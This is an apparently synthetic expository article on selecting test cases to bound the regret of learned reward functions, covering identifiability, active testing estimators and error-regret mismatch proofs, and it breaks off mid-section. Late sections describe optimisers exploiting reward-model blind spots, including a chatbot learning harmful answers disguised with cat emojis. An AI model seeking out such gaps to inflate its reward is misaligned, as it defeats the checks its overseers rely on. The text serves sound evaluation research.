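# Choosing Test Cases to Bound the Worst-Case Error of Learned Reward Functions

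## Reward functions, regret and ways of choosing tests

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer, from what people do or prefer, what an artificial agent should aim for. They produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An optimiser then searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers use these methods when nobody can write the goal as a formula, which is common in robotics, driving and the training of language models.

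Engineers usually check a learned reward function with a held-out test, which uses cases drawn at random from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. This measures performance on ordinary cases. An optimiser, however, searches for the highest score, which can occur in a situation that the data hardly contain. Several lines of research therefore choose test tasks, environments or questions deliberately and try to prove how bad the worst case can be. These proofs rest on assumptions about the possible reward functions, the model under test and the people who answer the questions.

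### States, policies and regret

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The agent collects some reward at every step, and the sum over a whole run is the return. Most authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

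return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy's value is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses against the best available policy. Let R be the true reward function, the one that scores outcomes as the person concerned would want them scored, and let R̂ be the learned estimate. Let π be an optimal policy for R and π̂ an optimal policy for R̂. If J(π, R) stands for the value of π under R, then

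regret of π̂ = J(π, R) − J(π̂, R).

Both terms in the regret use R, so a high score on R̂ does not by itself lower the regret. Usually nobody has written R down, so regret is hard to measure directly.

### From human data to a reward function

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstration is optimal or nearly so. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as a more general alternative to copying the demonstrated actions, because an optimiser can use the recovered function to train a new policy.

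Many tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game, and asked which clip was better. They assumed that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp R̂(1) / (exp R̂(1) + exp R̂(2)),

where R̂(1) and R̂(2) are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give a coin toss, and a lead of two points gives a preference about 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues fitted neural networks to the answers (a learned reward function of this kind is called a reward model) and allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Meanwhile a policy trained on the predicted reward, and people compared new clips of its behaviour. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human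 time sufficed for most of the tasks.

Optimisation changes which errors in R̂ matter, because it moves the policy towards states where R̂ is high, including some where R̂ is high only because the estimate is wrong.

### A delivery robot in towns without ice

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, described a robot whose designer had grass and dirt in mind when she wrote its reward function, and which then met lava. A milder case allows some arithmetic. A delivery robot learns its reward function in towns that have no ice. The reward for a route is

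−(minutes) + c × (minutes in crowded squares) + k × (minutes on ice),

where one point is the cost of an ordinary minute, and c and k are unknown. Townspeople compare routes. They prefer nine minutes of quiet streets to a six-minute route with one minute in a crowded square, so −9 ≥ −6 + c, and c is at most −3. They prefer that six-minute route to thirteen quiet minutes, so c is at least −7. More comparisons narrow c to about −5. None of them touches k, because the time on ice is zero on both sides of every comparison. A million further comparisons from the same towns would not help.

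Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, treat each noise-free answer as an inequality of this sort. The candidate set contains every reward function consistent with the answers so far. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it the feasible set and build it by intersecting the sets of reward functions that each piece of feedback allows. For the robot, the candidate set constrains c fairly tightly but does not constrain k.

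The kind of feedback affects how fast the candidate set shrinks. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by the volume of this set. In a small example with five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set, because one demonstration ranks the chosen action above every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two trajectories. Neither advantage helps narrow down k while every route is dry.

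Now the company sends the robot to a town with a frozen bridge. Over the bridge a delivery takes four minutes, two of them on ice. By road it takes ten. Without discounting, three members of the candidate set give these returns:

| k (points per minute on ice) | Over the bridge | By road | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −10 | bridge |
| −2 | −8 | −10 | bridge |
| −10 | −24 | −10 | road |

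All three fit the training data equally well. If the true k is −10 and the learned k is 0, the robot takes the bridge and its regret is 14 points. The opposite mistake, a needless detour, gives a regret of 6 points.

The robot's good record in dry towns is no evidence about k. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but when A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's last choice.

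Something similar happens with neural networks. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together on a simulated running task, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. When they increased the first agent's training from one million to eight million steps, it ran better but the new agents ran worse. They suspect that the comparisons used to train the reward model had become too concentrated on good running and included too little of the progression from bad running to good. In a two-room gridworld, the first agent mostly stayed in one room, and single reward models gave spurious high rewards in the other. Averaging five models fixed the failures in the gridworld. These environments were small and used simulated judges, so the results show that the failure occurs but give little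 evidence of how often it occurs in larger systems.

### Why one task cannot identify a reward function

Ice is a gap that anyone can see. A single task also leaves ambiguity about streets that the robot uses every day. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out its exact form for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for randomness in its actions. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

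f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

then makes exactly π optimal, where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. Every choice of v gives another reward function with the same behaviour.

With 100 street corners and four actions at each, the reward function has 400 unknowns. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities at each corner must sum to one. That leaves 100 unknowns that no amount of observation in this town can determine.

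The terms in v cancel only under the transition probabilities of the town where the data came from. On ice the wheels slip, so s′ follows a different distribution, and two reward functions that agreed on every dry street may recommend different routes. This difference can also help identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that observations from two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant.

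Some ambiguity in the reward function is harmless. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as an environment plus a task-specific reward, such as one for parking a car, which is added to the person's lasting preferences. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every task, and they prove that for rewards on states this holds exactly when the two differ by a constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a weaker requirement, under which ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same result in the intended application. At the frozen bridge, the choice of route changes at k = −3, so a robot that will only ever meet this bridge needs to know only which side of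 −3 the true value lies on. The threshold will be different at another bridge.

### Average error, largest error and regret

Tests of a learned reward function can bound its average error, its largest error, or the regret of the policy that optimises it. Suppose the true k is −10, the learned k is 0, and the robot spends one minute in a thousand of its travel on ice. The average error is then 0.01 points per minute, and the largest is 10. The regret is 14 points at the frozen bridge and zero in a dry town.

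Average error is always measured over a distribution of cases. For reward models, the usual measure is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with ties counting half. Accuracy on one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), strongly predicted performance when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It was less useful for reinforcement learning. In experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much poorer guide to which reward model would produce the better language model than accuracy on prompts from the training set, and the correlation was even negative. The case for a held-out test is therefore good when test and use share a distribution, but weakens as the distributions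 diverge.

A bound on the largest error also bounds regret. If R̂ is within ε of R everywhere, the value of any policy differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two functions, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 points. A small average error does not limit regret in this way unless the data have good coverage, meaning that they give enough probability to the situations the policy will reach. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows with both the average error and a coverage factor. Large errors do not always cause regret. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the same there, so the regret is zero under any reward function.

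The meaning of "worst-case regret" depends on what is allowed to vary. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the maximum over a fixed set of environments, with one unknown true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli take it over the set of candidate reward functions, with the application fixed. If the robot's candidates are k = 0 and k = −10, the bridge's worst-case regret is 14 and the road's is 6, so the cautious choice is the road. Adding k = −100 to the candidates raises the bridge's worst-case regret to 194. If k may be any positive or negative number, neither route has a finite guarantee, so k has to be limited by an assumption or by the answer to a question about ice.

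### How testers pick cases, and what for

Choosing tests at random requires no theory of where the system is weak, and the average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error on the distribution it was drawn from. However, a random sample can easily miss rare cases. If one town in a thousand has ice, a random sample of a hundred towns will include no towns with ice about 90% of the time.

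In active selection, the tester uses what is already known to choose the next case, looking for one on which the remaining candidates disagree. For the robot, the obvious question is whether people would rather have it take the frozen bridge or the road, and the answer cuts the candidate set at k = −3. Biyik and colleagues choose the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights most, averaged over the possible answers. Active selection works only as well as its measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule, picking the clips on which several fitted reward models disagreed most, and found that in some tasks it did worse than asking at random.

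An adversary chooses tests to expose failures. If a robot has learned a k of 0, an adversary would look for a long stretch of ice that saves almost no time. A route of twenty minutes entirely on ice, against twenty-one by road, gives a regret of 199 points. Such adversarial selection needs some way to recognise a failure, which for reward functions usually means a person's judgement. In theoretical work, the adversary can also be part of a proof. Amin and colleagues let "nature" choose the sequence of tasks and allow it to be hostile, so their limit on the agent's mistakes holds for any sequence. A search program that finds no failure does not establish such a limit unless it has covered every case.

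The right way to choose test cases depends on the aim. To estimate an error rate, a tester needs a sample with known selection probabilities, because thirty failures in a hundred hand-picked icy towns do not imply a 30% failure rate elsewhere. A tester who wants to find a failure needs only one bad case and can find it by any method. Identifying a reward function means narrowing the candidate set until the remaining functions are equivalent for the tester's purpose. Verifying a reward function often takes less work, because the tester has a specific function to check. For example, a single preference for the road over the frozen bridge refutes k = 0 without revealing the true k.

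### Training data and test data

Engineers can use the bridge question for training or testing. If they refit the reward function to the answer, the answer is training data, and a correct choice by the robot at that bridge afterwards is not independent evidence. If they leave the function unchanged and record whether it agrees with the answer, the answer is test data. Larian and colleagues use "machine teaching" to mean choosing feedback from which an agent learns a reward function, and "machine testing" to mean checking whether a learned function is aligned across environments.

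Questions that are good for training a model can be poor for testing it. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) studied this for ordinary predictive models. A learning algorithm gains little from cases where the answers are irreducibly noisy. If townspeople split evenly on whether the robot may cross a playground, asking again teaches it almost nothing, but those cases still add to its error rate, so an estimate must include them. Kossen and colleagues also found that testing a model on the cases where it is least certain tends to overstate its error, because those cases are harder than average, so the estimate needs reweighting. In one of their experiments, on an image classifier, a selection rule popular for training estimated test error less accurately than a simple rule based on the model's total uncertainty, including the part due to noise.

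## Random and weighted sampling of test cases

Chance decides which cases enter a random test, so a tester cannot bias it by hoping for a good result or by overlooking a condition such as ice. The same mathematics applies to a reward function with two weights and to a neural network that nobody understands. Any method that chooses its cases deliberately has to improve on random sampling.

### What a random sample guarantees

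Suppose each test case has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let p be the average loss over the whole distribution and p̂ the average over n independent random cases. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

A tester therefore needs n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) cases to come within t of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 cases and a margin of one point requires 18,445. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. The number required does not depend on the size of the model or on how many towns and streets exist.

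Hoeffding's bound is loose when the system passes every test, and a simpler argument does better. If the true failure rate is at least ε, the chance that n independent cases all pass is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). That chance falls to δ when

n = ln(1/δ)/ε.

If 300 random cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because ln(1/δ) ≈ 3 for δ = 0.05 and 3/300 = 1%. A one-sided Hoeffding bound on the same data gives only 7%. The confidence level describes the test procedure, meaning that a system that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a one in twenty chance of passing such a test.

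If some cases fail, the tester can set an upper limit on the failure rate by finding the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Three failures in 300 cases give an upper limit of about 2.6%, compared with the observed rate of 1%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) argued that researchers should change their usual practice and report classification results with a test-set bound of this kind.

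A failure rate below 1% can still mean nearly 100 failures in 10,000 uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure, which is infeasible when a person has to judge each one.

These bounds also count all failures equally, regardless of severity. For the delivery robot, a tester may prefer to estimate average regret, but the number of cases needed then grows with the square of the range of possible regret. If the regret of a single delivery can be between 0 and 200 points, Hoeffding's bound requires about 74,000 deliveries to estimate the average to within one point with 95% confidence. If the penalty for ice has no known limit, the regret has no known limit either, and the bound does not apply.

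### Fresh cases from the same distribution

The guarantees hold only for the distribution the tester sampled. A robot that fails on under 1% of deliveries in dry towns may fail on every icy delivery, and if the company later makes a tenth of its deliveries on ice, the overall failure rate can exceed 10%. An optimiser can cause a similar shift in the distribution even if the robot stays in the same towns.

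The cases must also be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to build or select the system. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 classifiers on the same 300 two-way questions, and all of them guess at random. Each is right half the time in the long run, but the best of them will score about 59% on this test. If the developer fixes the list of versions in advance, dividing δ by the number of versions corrects for this selection effect. The zero-failure test then needs about 990 cases for 1,000 versions, only three times as many as for one. But developers usually design each version after seeing how the last one scored, in which case there is no fixed list to correct for.

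Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) addresses this problem by letting the developer access the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers hardly change when a single test case changes. These answers reveal little about individual cases, so even a developer who queries the test set repeatedly cannot easily fit the next version to them.

In practice, reusing a test set seems to do less harm than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covered more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which participants repeatedly checked their models against one test set, and a second set, used once, decided the final ranking. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Because both sets belonged to the same competition, the result does not show whether a good score carries over to a new setting.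 Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world and models that exploit artefacts in the data among the problems with benchmarks.

### Correcting for the choice of cases

When failures are rare, most of the labels in a random test go to cases that the system handles well. Active testing, a framework from Kossen and colleagues, starts with a pool of N unlabelled cases and a budget of M labels, and labels the cases expected to be most informative. The raw average loss over cases that look likely to fail overstates the loss over the whole pool, however many of them the tester labels, so the method needs a correction.

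Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived the one that active testing uses. Suppose the tester has labelled m − 1 cases and picks the next case i from the remaining ones with probability q(i). Once its loss L(i) is known, the tester divides it by q(i). On average this quotient is

Σ q(i) × L(i)/q(i) = Σ L(i),

the total loss of all the remaining cases. Adding the losses already observed and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, at every step and for any choice of q.

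A plain average of these M estimates gives early labels more weight than late ones, even if the tester picks at random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combined them in a way that removes the effect of order. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Here Lₘ is the loss of the case picked at step m, and qₘ is the probability with which the tester picked it. Under random selection, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With a pool of 10,000 cases and a budget of 100, a first case that was fifty times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of 0.03, and one that was half as likely gets 1.99. The expected weight is 1 at every step. If the tester labels the entire pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average.

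The proof requires every remaining case to have some chance of selection. If the tester rules out a set of cases, the expected estimate is too low by exactly their total loss divided by N, which nobody can calculate without labelling them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with some small probability and following the chosen rule otherwise. This gives every case in the pool a chance of selection, but weighting cannot correct for cases missing from the pool, such as icy towns.

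### Where to spend the labels

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single test can be far off. How far depends on q, the probabilities with which the tester picks cases. Suppose a pool has four cases with losses 0, 1, 3 and 6, which total 10, and the tester picks each with probability proportional to its loss. The case with loss 3 then has probability 0.3, and dividing its loss by its probability gives 3/0.3 = 10. The case with loss 6 has probability 0.6, and 6/0.6 = 10. One label gives the exact total, whichever case the tester picks. When Kossen and colleagues let their method see the true losses in advance, it produced exact estimates from single labels.

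The losses are unknown until the cases are labelled, and the labels may be noisy. Kossen and colleagues therefore sample in proportion to the expected loss, which they estimate with a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels. For a classifier, this mostly means labelling the cases on which the surrogate and the tested model disagree.

The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the model under test. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Kossen and colleagues first chose test cases using the tested network's own uncertainty, and the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The best surrogate there was a random forest, a quite different kind of model that needs less compute. On a harder image set, the tested network was so confident in some of its mistakes that its own predictions understated their loss by orders of magnitude. An ensemble of networks identified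 most of these mistakes.

A difficulty remains if the surrogate was trained in the same dry towns as the delivery robot, because it may also assign no penalty to ice. The frozen bridge would then look safe and have a very low selection probability, so it would get a very large weight if it were sampled. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability to keep such weights bounded.

Good surrogates greatly reduced the number of labels needed. In a small synthetic regression problem, five chosen labels gave an estimate as stable as about forty random ones. For networks trained on 50,000 images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the two simpler image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The training and test images came from the same source, which makes the surrogate's task easier.

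### One hundred flagged cases

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 cases, and a program, perhaps a learned predictor of failures, flags 100 of them. The tester randomly draws 50 flagged cases and 50 unflagged ones. In this sample, ten flagged cases fail and no unflagged ones do.

| Group | Cases in pool | Tested | Failed | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20% | – |
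| Unflagged | 9,900 | 50 | 0 | 0% | about 6% |

The raw failure rate is 10 in 100, or 10%. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.2%, or about 20 failures in the whole pool. The weighted rate is a much better estimate of the average. But fifty passes in the unflagged group only limit its failure rate to about 3/50, or 6%, and a rate just under that would mean more than 500 unflagged failures.

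A random test of 100 cases would have been worse at finding failures. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, such a test finds none about 82% of the time. Finding none would still have bounded the whole pool's failure rate below 3%, because nearly all 100 tests would have fallen on unflagged cases. The chosen design moved half its tests to the flagged group, which found ten failures but doubled the upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged cases.

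The usual error bars do not reveal this. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a single active test, drawing repeatedly from the weighted losses already observed. The method has no proof of convergence, but in their experiments, nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time. Applied to the flagged cases, it would give a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points around the estimate of 0.2%. The fifty unflagged results are all zero, so redrawing from them cannot produce a failure.

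Weighting makes the estimate of an average more precise but does not bound the worst case. The estimate of 0.2% would be the same whether an unflagged failure wasted a minute or led to a regret of 199 points on a long stretch of ice.

### Predicting the loss on every case

Large weights are the weak point of LURE. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) avoids them by using the surrogate to predict the loss on every case in the pool and averaging the predictions. Labels serve only to improve the surrogate, so the tester can pick cases by any rule, including a deterministic one. A better surrogate improves the predictions for both old and new cases, whereas LURE cannot revise the weights of labels collected early under a poor surrogate.

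Their hardest test involved a change of distribution. They trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed, then estimated its loss on a pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens. Their selection rule favoured cases that were both uncertain and likely to matter for the loss. It mostly chose sevens at first, then moved on to other digits once it had enough information about sevens. The estimates were more accurate than LURE's, whose error sometimes jumped when an ambiguous or mislabelled digit was sampled.

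In a second experiment without distribution shift, a fixed surrogate that used no test labels estimated the loss of three image classifiers better than LURE did with up to 50 labels. When Kossen and colleagues (2022) tried a fixed surrogate on the digits with the missing sevens, both methods did badly.

This approach no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. Its error now comes mainly from the surrogate, and if the surrogate assigns no penalty to ice, the predicted regret at the frozen bridge is zero until a label from the ice corrects it. Berrada and colleagues found that with fixed surrogates that take little compute, this kind of estimate was in most cases clearly worse than LURE. The choice between the two depends on how far the tester trusts the surrogate, and that trust is hardest to justify for situations missing from its training data.

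### Language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and used it as a fixed surrogate throughout the test. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Across label budgets of up to 400, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for evaluating a model ten times larger. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, most of the gains remained, but they disappeared in the most difficult settings.

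The method failed once, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the test of a model of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues removed the 136 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, and the problem disappeared. About two thirds of those reviews had wrong labels. A confident model has a very high loss when the label is wrong, and if the surrogate was just as confident, the case also has a large weight. One wrong label can therefore distort a weighted estimate much more than a plain average.

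In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted LURE from classification to free-form answers, which a program reduced to a final choice it could check. They tried two measures of uncertainty, and neither version beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attributed the failure to the weights: when the surrogate wrongly rates a question as easy, that question is rarely sampled, but when it is, its label gets a large weight and dominates the estimate.

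Liu and colleagues' own method works like the example with the flagged cases. A smaller surrogate model answers every question ten times, and the tester sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. The tester then draws questions at random from each group, labels them, and weights the results by group size. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping, provided that each group gets at least one label, so a poor surrogate can waste labels but cannot bias the result.

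To divide the labels, they approximate a classical rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes each group's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. By this rule, the even split between flagged and unflagged cases was poor. If 20% of flagged cases and 0.1% of unflagged cases fail, the unflagged group should get about 89 of the 100 tests, even though the tester only wants the average.

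With 70 labels, the method cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach a given precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. In a test of GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. These savings are much smaller than the factors of two and four for image classifiers. A better division of labels among the groups would add little. In one series of tests, the method's error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, and an ideal division within the same five groups would have lowered it only to 82.8%.

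### Robots and general agents

In robotics, running the trials takes the most effort, because someone has to reset the scene each time and rearrange it for a new task. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats an evaluation as a grid of policies and tasks in which each cell has its own distribution of outcomes. A small neural network predicts the outcomes in every cell from the trials so far, using the wording of the instructions to relate similar tasks, such as picking up a milk carton and picking up a can. The program usually chooses the trial expected to give the most information, allowing for the effort of switching tasks, but one time in ten it chooses at random.

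Anwar and colleagues tried this on existing results from real and simulated robots, with 4 to 11 policies and 29 to 81 tasks. For the same evaluation effort, the chosen trials gave better estimates of each cell's mean than random ones, but were only marginally better at recovering the full distributions, which include the rare bad outcomes. Anwar and colleagues leave the search for the worst-performing tasks to future work and note that it would need a different way of choosing trials.

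Sometimes the tester only wants to know which agent is best. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) define a version of the problem in which an algorithm picks one task and two agents in each round, receives their scores and updates a ranking. The ranking's error runs from 0 to 1 and measures both whether the wrong agents are in the top few places and whether pairs of agents are in the wrong order. Averaging this error over all rounds favors algorithms that find a good ranking early.

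One study compared more than a dozen algorithms for ranking agents, most of which picked their tasks at random. On synthetic data with 8 agents and 50 tasks, averaging the scores was among the best methods, with an error of 0.003 for the top three places. On recorded results from 57 Atari games, averaging came last with an error of 0.242, compared with 0.033 for the Elo system from chess, which uses only wins and losses, and 0.019 for a voting-based method called Soft Condorcet Optimization. When agent rankings varied more across the synthetic tasks, the best method picked a small set of tasks that represented the different rankings in proportion. Its error was 0.037, against 0.046 for the next best method.

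Nash averaging, one of the algorithms, chose its tasks adversarially. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and an opponent picks the task on which agents score worst. Its error on the synthetic data was 0.124, about forty times that of plain averaging. Lanctot and colleagues explain that the opponent concentrates on tasks whose rankings may be far from the true overall one, so the result overfits to them. The true ranking in this experiment was a consensus across tasks, so focusing on hard tasks could only distort the estimate. But a tester who wants to know how badly an agent can do has good reason to seek out those tasks.

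## Why a low average error can leave a large regret

A random held-out test can miss the situations that an optimiser seeks out. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a learned reward function has a low average error but its optimal policy has a high regret. They asked which data distributions rule this out.

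### When a data distribution is safe

Let D be a distribution over pairs of a state and an action, from which an engineer draws the data for a reward function. Fluri and colleagues measure error relative to the range of the true reward function R, its highest value minus its lowest. They measure regret relative to the gap in value between the best and the worst policy, so it runs from 0 to 1. The engineer sets a limit ε on the average error and a limit L on the regret. D is safe if every reward function R̂ with

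E_D |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R) ≤ ε

leads to a regret below L, whichever of its optimal policies the agent follows.

A single bad R̂ within the error limit makes D unsafe, even if no real learning algorithm would produce it. The definition uses the exact average error over D, so even unlimited random samples from D would not solve the problem.

The first theorem shows that if D gives positive probability to every state-action pair, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe. Every pair contributes to the average, so as the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on each pair must shrink too. Once R̂ is close enough to R on every pair, the policies that are optimal under R̂ also do well under R.

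### How small the average error must be

Fluri and colleagues also prove that D is safe whenever

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D(s, a) × L.

Here range(J) is the difference in value between the best and worst policies, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the least likely state-action pair under D.

The terms in the condition above come from a short calculation. If the least-covered pair has probability d, the errors on all pairs add up to at most ε × range(R)/d, which happens when the whole error is on that pair. A policy's discounted visits to any pair total at most 1/(1 − γ), so the errors can distort the comparison between the best policy and the learned one by at most ε × range(R)/(d(1 − γ)). Keeping this below L × range(J) gives the condition without the √2. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to that factor.

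Suppose γ is 0.9 and range(J) is ten times range(R), the largest ratio possible at this discount. If the least-covered pair has a probability of one in a million and the engineer allows a regret of 0.1, then

ε < 0.1/√2 × 10 × 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000007,

or about 7 in 100 million. Even if a random test found no errors at all, it would need some 42 million cases to establish this with 95% confidence, assuming that no single error exceeds the range of R. A language model can give far more than a million different responses, so its least-covered response is much rarer still.

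### Bad policies that the data hardly cover

In practice an engineer accepts some fixed average error ε, such as 1%. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and D gives the state-action pairs it visits a total probability below ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is then unsafe. An R̂ can give the highest true reward to every pair the bad policy visits and agree with R everywhere else. The bad policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under R̂. R̂ differs from R by at most the full range of R, and only on pairs with a total probability below ε, so the average error stays below ε.

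Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. The training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so the reward model can overrate such answers with hardly any effect on its average error. A chatbot trained to maximise that reward may then learn to give them.

This result does not cover a bad policy that passes through familiar situations first, such as one that drives a robot along dry streets before it reaches the ice. For optimisation without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues derived an exact criterion that covers such policies. It is a list of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. Their coefficients depend on the true reward function and the transition probabilities, so an engineer can compute them only in small examples where both are known.

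A corollary extends the problem to every distribution D, provided that at least 1/ε policies each have a regret of L or more and no two of them share a state-action pair. Under D, the probabilities of these policies' sets of pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one set has a probability of ε or less, and the construction above works for that policy. If ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. A chatbot has that many if it can give harmful answers in a hundred languages or codes.

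The corollary applies to deliberately chosen distributions as well as natural ones, because giving more weight to one neglected style of answer means giving less to others. With enough separate bad policies, no choice of distribution makes a fixed threshold on average error safe. The tester needs another measure, such as the largest error, which limits regret whatever answers the policy gives, or the regret of the optimised policy itself. She can also look at where R̂ is high before choosing her cases. The proof doesn't cover this approach, because it fixes D first and then picks the worst R̂ for it.

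### What a penalty for changing the policy does

Engineers often penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reward training. Training then maximises J(π, R̂) − λω(π), where ω measures how far the policy has moved and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A weaker form of the encouraging theorem still holds. If D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy.

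The negative result still holds. Fluri and colleagues take a deterministic policy with the worst possible value and show that D is unsafe if the pairs this policy visits have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C depends on the environment, the penalty and L. Bad behaviour therefore has to be rarer in the data before the proof applies, but optimising the learned reward can still produce it.

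For language models, the usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's responses. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R̂/λ), where R̂ is the learned reward and λ is the penalty weight, and rescales. Suppose λ = 1 and a harmful response has an old probability of one in a million. If its learned reward is 18.4 points above every other response's, the new policy produces it 99% of the time. An error of 18.4 points on this response adds only about 0.00002 points to the average error under the old policy. For a response a thousand times rarer, the error would have to be 25.3 points to have the same effect, but it would add only about 1/700 as much to the average.

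Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Data drawn from the reference model are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference model gives with low enough probability. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

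### Labels on the optimised policy's own behaviour

One reply is that engineers can collect fresh labels on whatever the optimised policy does. Let e(π) be the average error of R̂ over the situations that a policy π visits, in reward points and with the usual discounting. For the best policy π and the learned policy π̂,

regret ≤ (e(π) + e(π̂)) / (1 − γ).

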